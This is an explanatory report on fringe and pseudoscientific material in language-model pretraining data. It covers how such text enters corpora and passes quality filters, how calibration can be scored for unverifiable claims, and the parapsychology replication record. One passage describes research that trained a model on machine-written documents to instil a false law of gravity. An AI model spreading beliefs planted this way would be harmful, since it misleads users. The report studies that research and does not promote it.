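# Fringe and pseudoscientific archival material in language model training data and its effect on calibration

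## What is fringe material, and what does it mean for a model to be calibrated about it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. Some of that text is fringe material, which argues for claims that most specialists reject or do not take seriously, such as telepathy or dowsing. Training on this material may make a model too confident in claims that are false or that nobody can check.

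Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its internal numbers are then adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false, so a spiritualist journal and a physics textbook both enter as tokens to predict. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, often made by people. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and can state how sure it is.

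Old documents usually have to go through optical character recognition (OCR) before either stage. This software converts a picture of a page into text that a computer can search and copy. It sometimes misreads characters or loses the layout, for instance by reading straight across two columns as if they were one.

### Four kinds of text

Discredited science consists of claims once published as science and since refuted, withdrawn or shown to be fraudulent. N-rays are an example. The physicist René Blondlot announced this new form of radiation in the spring of 1903. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, hundreds of papers on the subject soon followed, 26 of them by Blondlot. The rays supposedly passed through wood and metal but not through water, and a brick could store them. In the summer of 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory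 and secretly removed the prism meant to spread the rays into a spectrum. Blondlot went on reporting the same spectrum. Wood's letter appeared in *Nature* that September, and within months almost no one believed in N-rays.

Telepathy is a contested fringe research topic that, unlike N-rays, still has defenders and an active literature. In the 1880s the French physician Charles Richet, who later won a Nobel Prize for other work, had one person draw a playing card at random and concentrate on it while another guessed the suit. The guesser was right 789 times in 2,927 trials, where chance would give about 732. *The origin of randomization*, a statistician's account of the episode, puts the probability of so large a departure from chance at about 1.5%. A small number of researchers have run laboratory experiments on telepathy and related claims ever since. Most scientists remain unpersuaded,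 and the two sides dispute both the statistics and the controls.

An unverifiable report describes an alleged event that no available evidence can now confirm or refute. *Phantasms of the Living* (1886), a two-volume survey of apparitions by Edmund Gurney, Frederic Myers and Frank Podmore, is based on 702 such reports. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Ghosts and Apparitions in Psi Research (Overview)*, the public sent in these accounts after appeals in the press, and the three men often interviewed the witnesses and their families. The Society for Psychical Research published the survey and also runs the encyclopedia. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attacked the book, and the Peirce Edition Project's *Abstracts of Selected Case Studies* lists thirty-one cases he cited and fourteen more that came up in Gurney's replies and the rejoinders. Peirce and Gurney argued from the same accounts.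 The witnesses are long dead, and a reader today has little more evidence than Peirce had.

The last kind is an error made in digitising a reliable source. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The digitising process joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. A translation slip later reinforced the error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and by April 2025 the phrase appeared in 22 papers. Nobody ever argued for the term, so there is no doctrine to rebut or author to distrust.

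### Why the boundary is disputed

N-rays are now easy to tell from X-rays, but it is much harder to state a rule that would sort every document as science or pseudoscience. Philosophers call this the demarcation problem. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would contradict it. The usual objection is that this criterion admits fields such as astrology, which makes testable predictions that have failed. Pigliucci's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the converse case of string theory, which physicists count as science although nobody can currently test it. In 1983 Larry Laudan concluded that the question was hopeless and that philosophers should drop the word "pseudo-science". Pigliucci quotes that advice and rejects it, as do most philosophers who still work on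 the subject. They tend to treat scientific standing as a matter of degree, or as a family resemblance with no single defining trait.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), in its 2025 revision, describes virtual unanimity that creationism, astrology, homeopathy and dowsing are pseudosciences, but almost complete disagreement about the criteria for pseudoscience. One researcher collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists. Whether a claim is pseudoscientific also depends on when it is made. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but claiming today that it is exactly right would be pseudoscientific.

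Two of the encyclopedia's points matter for anyone assembling a corpus. First, a verdict on a whole document does not settle the sentences inside it, since a creationist book may describe the structure of DNA correctly and a good chemistry book may get it wrong. Second, if pseudoscience is whatever conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available on a subject, then specialists in that subject have to identify it, and no general-purpose test can replace them. Well-known doctrines are therefore easy to list, but an obscure journal on an obscure topic needs a reader who knows the field.

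### False claims, useful documents

A document full of false claims can still be good evidence of what people believed, tried and argued. MIT Libraries (2011) present Blondlot's N-ray book in this way, including the photographs he offered as proof. The Society of American Archivists explains in its dictionary entry for *authenticity* that an authentic record is genuine and free from tampering, but that authenticity alone does not make its content reliable. For example, a letter describing a ghost can have the right ink and signature even if there was no ghost.

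Fringe work has also contributed research methods. Richet's card trials were among the earliest randomised experiments. *The origin of randomization* relays the philosopher Ian Hacking's explanation that random assignment makes most sense where investigators know nothing about the causes at work and have every reason to suspect fraud, and psychical research met both conditions. A century earlier, in 1784, a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin tested the healing force that Franz Mesmer called animal magnetism. It compared the supposed treatment with a sham one without letting subjects or investigators know which was which, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably the first attempt at controlled experiments. Removing every trace of mesmerism from a corpus would also remove the record of these experiments.

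### Credence, calibration and truthfulness

A credence is the probability that a person or model gives to a claim. Credences are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true, so that nine in ten of the claims held at 0.9 are true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Unlike calibration, which has to be measured across many answers, truthfulness in this sense can be judged one answer at a time.

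Researchers measure a model's credence either from the probabilities it computes for possible outputs or by asking it to state a number. The two can differ, partly because of post-training. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings distorts the internal probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained this way could state confidences that were more reliable than their output probabilities. But stated numbers may partly reflect how the question was asked.

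Two scores are standard. Write p for the credence in a claim and y for the truth, with y = 1 if the claim is true and y = 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

Zero is perfect. In expectation, a model gets its best score by reporting the probability it really holds, so shading the number up or down does not pay. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims into bands by confidence, usually ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each band. It then averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of claims in it:

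ECE = sum over bands of (claims in band ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 claims, and 70 of them are true. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2, so if the test contains no other claims, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. If the test also contains 100 claims assigned 0.6, of which 60 are true, those claims have no gap and the overall ECE falls to 0.1. The Brier score for the first 100 claims alone is 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.25. If the model had assigned 0.7 to each of these claims, its ECE on them would be zero and its Brier score 0.21.

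That last 0.21 is there because the model still does not distinguish the 70 true claims from the 30 false ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings ECE to zero without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score penalises both miscalibration and this failure to separate answers, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes. Averaging can also hide errors on fringe claims. If they make up 1% of a test and the model's confidence is off by 0.5 on every one, they can add at most 0.005 to the ECE. A model can therefore look well calibrated overall while being badly miscalibrated about parapsychology, so fringe claims need a separate score.

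### When there is no answer key

Both formulas require y, which nobody knows for an unverifiable report. Suppose a model gives each of the 702 accounts in *Phantasms of the Living* a credence of 0.05 that the apparition was more than imagination or coincidence. If none of them were, the calibration gap is 0.05. If about 35 were, the gap is close to zero, and if all of them were, it is 0.95. The Brier score could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.9025. Because the model's answers are the same in every case, calculation alone can't narrow these ranges.

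Existing tests share this problem, even ConfidenceBench, which has a category of "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The model cannot know the answer, but the question writers checked it. High-performing models tended to report 25% confidence, the chance level for four options, even though their guesses were right far more often than that. Their caution is mildly reassuring, but a guess about a kiosk draws on ordinary knowledge of kiosks, so the result is weak evidence of how well calibrated they would be about a ghost story.

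Solved cases are a sensible starting point for setting a credence about similar unsolved ones. The US Defense Department's office for unexplained sightings, AARO, has traced hundreds of reports to balloons, birds, drones, satellites and aircraft, according to an official statement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. More than 900 others lack enough data for analysis. The solved cases have better data, so calibration on them cannot show that the same rate of explanations holds for the others.

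Could an evaluator put in a best guess for y? Suppose the evaluator gives the claim probability q. The expected squared error of a model that says p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the model, so the score measures only the distance between the model's credence and the evaluator's. That distance is still useful to know if the evaluator is a good judge, which is the case for the first substitute, comparison with specialist opinion. The comparison has to be with specialists because many members of the public believe in the paranormal. Hoogeveen, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, found that 10–20% of Dutch respondents endorsed most single paranormal phenomena, and that 55.6% believed in at least one with considerable certainty. A model that matched those rates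 would reflect how many people believe the claims rather than how likely the claims are to be true. Choosing the specialists is also difficult, because it takes expertise to recognize expertise. Plato's Socrates met this problem when he concluded that only a physician can tell a physician from a quack. Here, the choice affects the score because parapsychologists and experimental psychologists would give different values of q.

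A model's consistency can be checked without knowing the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents tests for questions whose true answer exists but is unknown. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which. Similarly, in an old letter, "she saw her brother's figure in the hour he died" cannot be more probable than "her brother died in that hour", and rewording a claim should not change the probability a model gives it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) divides such differences by a measure of spread, so that a given gap counts for more near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.01 to 0.05 scores roughly three times as badly as moving from 0.50 to 0.54.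 This suits fringe claims, most of which belong near 0. Passing these checks proves little about calibration, however, because a model that believed every ghost story equally would also do well. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) describes a model that was 100% consistent because it labelled every pair of sentences "equivalent".

Attribution replaces a claim with one that can be checked. No one knows whether "The house was haunted" is true, but a reader can verify "The witness reported footsteps on the stairs" by reading the letter. However, attribution doesn't tell the reader whether to believe the witness, and a model that attributes everything treats Blondlot and Wood alike.

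The last option is to abstain. By Lin and colleagues' definition, a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness separately. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. For the ghost letter, the most useful answer probably combines several of these options, giving what the witness reported, the fact that no one can now check it, and how likely specialists think such things are in general.

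### Reproducing, describing, believing

The notion of a model's credence needs refining, because three different things can happen after a model trains on one of Blondlot's papers. It may reproduce the text, completing a sentence word for word when given the opening. It may accurately describe a claim as someone's, saying, for instance, that Blondlot reported in 1903 that water blocks N-rays. Or it may believe the claim, meaning that it asserts the claim and also uses it across varied questions and tasks, for example by recommending a water tank as a shield against N-rays when a user asks for help designing a laboratory. "Belief" here refers to behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.

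Only the last of these is a calibration failure, but the others are easy to mistake for it. Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original bacteriology papers, and GPT-3 consistently filled in "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. This is good evidence that the phrase entered the training data between those older models and GPT-3. It shows that GPT-3 reproduced the phrase, but not whether it would have recommended the technique to a biologist. Short answers can be just as ambiguous. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The same words would have been a correct description if "according to superstition" had come before them.

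Belief comes in degrees. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained a model on machine-written documents that all treated a false law of gravity as true, with the force falling with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage stating it. A single question, whether it asks for a calculation or a critique, can therefore give the wrong idea of what a model believes. For this reason, the paper's tests of belief depth cover direct answers, whether the model uses the claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly, and whether the claim survives a challenge. Real fringe documents are seldom so uniform, and the same corpus often contains refutations, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such split beliefs.

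## How does fringe material reach a training corpus, and what do quality filters do with it?

A fringe document can affect a model only if developers collect it for the pretraining corpus and their filters keep it. Outsiders can rarely observe either step. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that even the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, who released their models' weights, did not release the pretraining data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from public corpora, chiefly C4, The Pile, Dolma, RedPajama and FineWeb. Developers of the strongest current models may collect and filter their data differently.

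### Routes into the corpus

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007 and holds more than 250 billion pages (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025, *Essential-Web v1.0*). Any ordinary web page can enter a training corpus this way, including blogs, forums and shops selling remedies. So can summaries of older material. For example, a Society for Psychical Research web page describes the society's journal archive by category, starting with first-hand accounts of apparent precognition and telepathy.

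Fringe journals are also often free to read. The *Journal of the Society for Psychical Research* has appeared since 1884 and describes itself as peer-reviewed. Only members can read its back issues up to 2013 in full in an online library, so a crawler would normally miss them there. But the Internet Archive has hosted a scan of the University of Toronto's copy of volume 8 since 2007. Other journals are easier to access. The blog post *lexscien opportunity lost* (Ruffles, 2015) mentions free issues on the website of the Society for Scientific Exploration, which publishes the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*. It also lists free issues of the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which closed in 2010. A personal website now hosts some of these, retrieved from the Internet Archive, as *European Journal of Parapsychology archives*.

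FineWeb's extraction software works on HTML pages, so a journal issue that exists only as a PDF probably never reaches that corpus. It could still reach a corpus such as Dolma, which includes a separate collection of academic papers.

Scanned books are another route. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, totaling 242 billion tokens. Some are very likely about spiritualism or the occult, but the published subject counts are too coarse to show how many. A companion paper, *Institutional Books - Visual Elements* (2026), counts 16,738 illustrated volumes under "Philosophy. Psychology. Religion", a Library of Congress class that also includes parapsychology and the occult. Other libraries could add more. The Online Books Page reports no copyright renewals for issues of the *Journal of the American Society for Psychical Research*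 before 1964, so those issues are probably free to reuse in the United States.

Government files are a smaller route. The CIA's online reading room includes declassified papers from Stargate, a programme that tried to gather intelligence by remote viewing, the claimed ability to perceive distant places by mind alone. Many are scans of typed or handwritten pages, so a corpus would contain the OCR output, including any errors. There seems to be no published count of such pages in any open corpus.

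Much fringe material has no route into a training corpus yet. The Society for Psychical Research's manuscripts at Cambridge fill 160 metres of shelving, and the Psi Encyclopedia's *Society for Psychical Research Archives* describes their digitisation as limited in some areas.

### What audits have counted

No one appears to have published a census of fringe text in C4, The Pile, FineWeb or Dolma. Audits usually rank the largest sources, so they reveal little about small ones. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the web domains contributing the most tokens are Google Patents, Nature and the journal publisher Frontiers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of the domains in OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, supplied 75% of its documents. A parapsychology journal would be among the other 99% of domains. The paper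 also lists L. Ron Hubbard among the most prevalent authors in Books3, the part of The Pile made up of copyrighted e-books. Hubbard founded Scientology but also wrote a great deal of pulp fiction, and a count by author does not separate his Scientology writing from his fiction.

The nearest thing to a census concerns medicine. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated how many documents support each of 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim they chose two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and counted the documents containing both. Many of these mentioned the two words in unrelated places, so the researchers took a sample in which the words were within 200 characters of each other. They then had the language model GPT-4o label each sampled document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The estimate is a product of three numbers:

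supporting documents ≈ documents with both keywords × share with the keywords close together × share of those that support the claim

The table gives some of the results. The percentages leave out documents labelled unclear.

| Claim | Supporting documents in Dolma | Share supporting, Dolma | Share supporting, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% | 44% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 27,000 | 30% | C4 predates COVID |
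| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 7,200 | 52% | 50% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 75% |
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 330 | 66% | 95% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% | 4% |

The famous claims have far more supporting documents, but they also attract rebuttals. Few people write against magnet therapy, so most of the documents that take a side support it. Many claims in parapsychology are probably more like magnet therapy, though nobody has counted. This difference may affect what models learn, since Jia and colleagues found that a model's tendency to repeat a claim followed the share of supporting documents more closely than their number. None of three models trained on open corpora denied the fluoride or magnet claims. With only 12 claims, this evidence is suggestive at best, and the estimates are rough because each depends on at most 100 sampled documents and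 on GPT-4o's labels.

Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few from peer-reviewed research. Work on The Pile has instead examined where somebody could plant medical misinformation.

### How to make a census

Researchers could count fringe text by web address, subject or claim, and lists of addresses already exist. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two public lists into 2,672 domains with known credibility problems and labels 153 of them as conspiracy sites. The rating site Media Bias/Fact Check has a more relevant category, "conspiracy-pseudoscience", with 433 sources, according to *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (2024). Such lists need checking, because when *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers* (2021) merged four of them, the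 result included imdb.com, the film database. They also work badly for archives, because archive.org hosts psychical research and unrelated material at the same address.

Counting documents by subject would find more fringe material. Hojel and colleagues labelled 23.6 billion web documents with subject codes modelled on the Dewey Decimal library system, which places parapsychology and the occult in the 130s. They also released a one-trillion-token sample sorted by the first two digits of the code, so researchers could extract the documents coded 13 without training a model. Each document also has labels for technical correctness and text-extraction errors, but a small language model assigned them, so some will be wrong.

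A subject code does not separate an article promoting telepathy from one debunking it, so the census would also need stance labels like those Jia and colleagues used. By checking 500 randomly chosen documents by hand, people could estimate a share near 40% to within about four percentage points. The census would be most informative if it counted documents before and after each filter, because a count of the finished corpus alone cannot show what the filters removed.

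### The filters in order

Penedo and colleagues documented each stage of building FineWeb, a dataset Hugging Face made from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They started with a blocklist of web addresses meant to remove adult content, so a dowsing site would normally pass. A developer could add the *CRED-1* domains to such a list, but this would remove accurate pages on those sites and miss every fringe document hosted elsewhere.

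Software then extracted the main text from each page and discarded pages that did not look like English. Simple rules removed documents with unsuitable word counts, too few common words or too much repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

Next came deduplication, the removal of near-identical documents. The method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and compares compact fingerprints of the runs. If s is the share of runs that two documents have in common, FineWeb's settings detect the match with probability

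P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance of a match is 77% at s = 0.75 and almost 99% at s = 0.85. OCR errors lower s because one misread word changes five runs. If one copy of an article is clean and the other has one word in twenty garbled at random, about 77% of the runs in each copy still match. That makes s about 0.63, and the chance of a match falls to roughly 30%. A badly scanned article can therefore stay in the corpus alongside a clean copy.

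Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. When they tried deduplicating across all snapshots, the text that remained from the oldest ones was worse than the text removed, with more adverts and keyword lists. With separate deduplication, a page that stays online for years can appear once in every snapshot. Many low-credibility sites last that long; Loth and colleagues found a median domain age of 14 years. University websites also last for years, so this repetition need not favour fringe material.

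FineWeb then applied more rules, some from C4 and some new. (The paper's datasheet puts deduplication after these rules, while its main text puts it before them.) Two of the new rules remove a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, such as a full stop, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. On a normal web page, a whole paragraph counts as one line, so most lines end in a full stop. A scanned article may instead keep the line breaks of the printed page. If only 40 of its 400 lines end a sentence, the ratio is 10% and the whole article is removed, however accurate it is. The finished FineWeb dataset has 15 trillion tokens.

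None of these rules tests whether a claim is true, and neither do the rules behind *Essential-Web v1.0*, which removed 90.5% of 248.4 billion documents because they were duplicates, were not in English, or failed checks on things like length and repetition.

### A classifier trained on another model's scores

Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus, by adding a quality classifier as the last filtering step. Grading all 15 trillion tokens with a large language model would have cost too much, so they used one to grade a sample and trained a much smaller model to predict its grades.

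To build FineWeb-Edu, a team at Hugging Face asked Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under the team's prompt, a page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic and a second for addressing that topic, even in a superficial or disorganised way. It earns a third for coherent text that introduces concepts from school curricula, a fourth for resembling a textbook chapter in a clear and consistent style, and a fifth for being outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning. The team aimed the prompt at grade-school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages.

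The prompt has no criteria for the page's accuracy, authorship or evidence. Llama could still give an astrology page a low score as not "appropriate for educational use", but the instructions leave that judgment to the model.

The small classifier starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes to represent a text. A linear regression then turns these numbers into a score. The team fitted it on 410,000 of Llama's scores and tested it on the other 50,000. They kept pages that scored at least 3, and at this threshold the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% against Llama's decisions. (F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama would also keep with the share of Llama's picks that the classifier kept.) The filter kept about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Models trained on these tokens scored higher on two exam-style tests, rising from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57%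 on ARC, which helps explain why such classifiers have become popular.

The embedding model can process only 512 tokens at a time, or a little under 400 words, so a long document's score may depend entirely on its opening. Such a score could be misleading for the PDF of the January 2026 issue from the Society for Psychical Research (2026), where text extraction turns part of the cover into a column of broken letters, followed by the table of contents.

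### What the classifiers measure

The most direct evidence on whether quality filters select for factual reliability comes from an older type of filter. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no statistically detectable difference in scores (p = 0.085). With so many articles, the test would have detected a large difference, so the filter was not selecting for reliability. No one has tested whether the result holds for parapsychology papers.

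In opinion pieces from US school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the same filter's score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9. If this holds for fringe material, a witness's letter about an apparition would score lower than a long impersonal essay about apparitions, even though the letter is better historical evidence.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (May 2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style more directly, on newer classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, then scored both versions. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. With a threshold of 3, about 6% of the documents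 passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier only after rewriting (the abstract says about 7%). Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

The rewriting model may also have cut clutter or made explanations clearer, which might deserve a higher score. But it was supposed to preserve each document's claims, so any false claim would remain in the version that passed. Part of the problem is the scores the classifiers learned from. When people graded 100 documents using the same prompt, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose these documents for their large score changes, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

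A study that first appeared in October 2025 explains why a document can pass without looking much like the material a developer wanted. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers trained to tell a small high-quality reference set from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document the score

score = p(reference) ÷ [p(reference) + p(web)]

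where each p is how likely the document is under that source. Suppose document A has likelihoods of 2 under the reference set and 1 under the web, in some tiny unit, and document B has 10 and 20. B is much more typical of the reference set, but A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.33. A wins because it is so unlike ordinary web text.

The experiments fit this account. As the filter became stricter, models generally did better on a science test, but with most reference sets they eventually became worse at predicting the reference text. The researchers also built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on web text filtered against it reached 53.8%. The researchers conclude that these filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that the "quality" they measure is closer to similarity of style or subject. FineWeb-Edu's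 classifier learned from graded scores instead of a reference set, so the formula does not describe it exactly.

Developers can include accuracy in the criteria for a quality filter. For *GAPERON*, a French-English model project, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used Llama to label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. The grading prompt listed six criteria: accuracy (factual reliability and credible sources), clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A small classifier was then trained to imitate the labels. It rarely confused the extremes, rating 77 of 1,462 low-quality test documents as high. But accuracy is only one of the six criteria, and the classifier uses only the first 512 tokens, without checking claims against other sources, so it may have learned what reliable writing usually looks like. Godey and colleagues do not report how it treats fringe material.

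### What probably passes

These results suggest that a filter may accept a fringe paper written in academic prose but reject an accurate archival page that was badly scanned. This is an inference, since no published study seems to have run both kinds of document through the same filter.

The lead article in the society's January 2026 issue shows why the first half is plausible. James Houran and Brian Laythe had ChatGPT-4o and GitHub Copilot grade their own equation for estimating the evidence for life after death, and the models gave it 72% and 81%. The article has an abstract, a method section, effect sizes and dozens of references, so its format is much closer to a psychology paper than to the adverts and keyword lists that filters are good at removing. FineWeb-Edu favors school-level text, which may count against the article but would also count against a sound psychology paper. An encyclopedia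 article that explains telepathy in simple, impersonal language may be the most likely to pass.

Perplexity measurements by Penedo and colleagues give some indirect support for this. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had lower perplexity on arXiv papers than one trained on FineWeb (23.4 against 32.3) but higher perplexity on books (24.0 against 22.1). The filter therefore seems to favour academic writing over books, though perplexity does not show how many documents of each kind passed it.

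Filtering rules written for web pages can also classify a careful Victorian report as junk because its scan contains OCR errors, printed line breaks and running headers. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) measured the share of sentences without OCR errors in digitised library books. Many books from the early 1900s scored well, while the quality of older ones varied widely. Common errors included "!" for "l" and ";" for "j". A Victorian report would avoid the web rules if it arrived in a curated book collection, so for old documents the route into the corpus may matter more than the content.

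This inference would be easy to test because the FineWeb-Edu classifier is public. A researcher could match each of a few hundred parapsychology articles with a mainstream psychology article of similar length, date and style, then score both sets to see whether the classifier penalises the subject. Adding realistic OCR errors to the mainstream articles and scoring them again would show how much damage makes them score lower than the fringe ones.

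## How confident should a model be in a parapsychological claim?

Parapsychology makes a good test case because its papers look much like other psychology papers. Its journals publish controlled experiments, significance tests and meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), yet most scientists reject its conclusions. Parapsychologists call the abilities they study "psi". These include telepathy, in which information passes between people without any known channel, and precognition, in which someone senses a future event that nobody could have predicted.

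### The case for psi

The best-known recent defence of parapsychological claims is *The Experimental Evidence for Parapsychological Phenomena* (Cardeña, 2018), a review in *American Psychologist*, the main journal of the American Psychological Association. It covers more than 750 studies, according to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The review concludes that the evidence gives "cumulative support for the reality of psi" and is comparable to the evidence for established phenomena in psychology, as quoted by Lund University, where Cardeña is a professor.

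The argument for precognition depends on many studies because the effects are small. *Feeling the Future* (2011), by the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem, cites a meta-analysis of 309 precognition experiments by 62 investigators. Hit rates were slightly above chance, but it would take 46 unpublished null results for every published study to make the overall result non-significant. That many unpublished failures are hard to believe, but the calculation does not account for errors in the published studies.

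The main evidence for telepathy comes from ganzfeld experiments, which *Optimising methodological practices within psychology* (Pooley, 2024) describes in detail. The participant sits in mild sensory deprivation while a sender elsewhere views a randomly chosen picture or video clip. The participant describes aloud whatever comes to mind, then rates how well each of several candidates, usually four, matches the experience. The session is a hit if the top-rated candidate is the one the sender viewed. With four candidates, guessing gives 25% hits, and proponents' meta-analyses have typically reported around 30%.

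Pooley also reviewed the ganzfeld meta-analyses and found that their results change with the rules for including studies. A reviewer who already knows the studies' results can therefore shift the pooled figure, even without meaning to. Other psi meta-analyses have similar problems. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) criticises a recent one that reported a positive effect, because most of its studies were exploratory and about 40% had not been peer reviewed.

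### Bem's experiment and its replications

Bem's 2011 paper reported nine precognition experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the experiments gave statistically significant results. In the first, 100 Cornell students each completed 36 trials. On each trial, a student saw two curtains on a screen and clicked the one that seemed to have a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click, so a correct choice could not come from any information available at the time.

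On the 1,560 trials with erotic pictures, the students were right 53.1% of the time, 48 more hits than the 780 expected by chance. On the other trials they scored 49.8%. Bem put the probability of scoring that high on the erotic trials by luck at about 1%. That makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because even the hit rate that best fits the data, 53.1%, makes the result only about 19 times as likely as guessing does. The nine experiments together look far stronger, with a combined probability of about 1 in 75 billion under chance.

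Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues replied in 2011 that Bem's methods closely resembled those of mainstream psychologists. In the summary given by Wiseman and Watt's *Study preregistration* (2026), this meant that many ordinary psychological findings could be spurious too. Critics suspected that Bem had, for example, tried several analyses or settled on hypotheses after seeing the data. Either practice makes a false positive much more likely than the published statistics imply.

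In the Transparent Psi Project, reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment under much stricter conditions. Before it began, a panel of 15 proponents and 14 opponents of psi, including Bem, agreed on the design and on a conclusion for each possible outcome. Their agreement on the design mattered because Bem had criticised an earlier failed replication for its choice of pictures. The software sent each result directly to a public database, so nobody could quietly drop a bad session. Experimenters had to pass a filmed practice session, and outside auditors checked the software and the data.

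Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people on 37,836 trials with erotic images. The hit rate was 49.89%, about 40 fewer hits than expected by chance. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that this result was 72 times more likely if people guess at random than if they do better than chance. The design had more than a 95% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 51%, but it would usually miss one of 50.2% or lower, so the result does not rule out a very small effect.

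Some parapsychologists suggest that gifted guessers and people with a "negative" gift cancel each other out. If so, people who did well on odd-numbered trials should also have done well on even-numbered ones, but the correlation was only 0.026. The experimenters' belief in psi also made no detectable difference.

Walleczek and colleagues then ran three more studies with the same procedures, testing 26,483 people in total. The first had as many trials as the Transparent Psi Project, and the other two had several times as many.

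| Study | Trials in the main test | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bem | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

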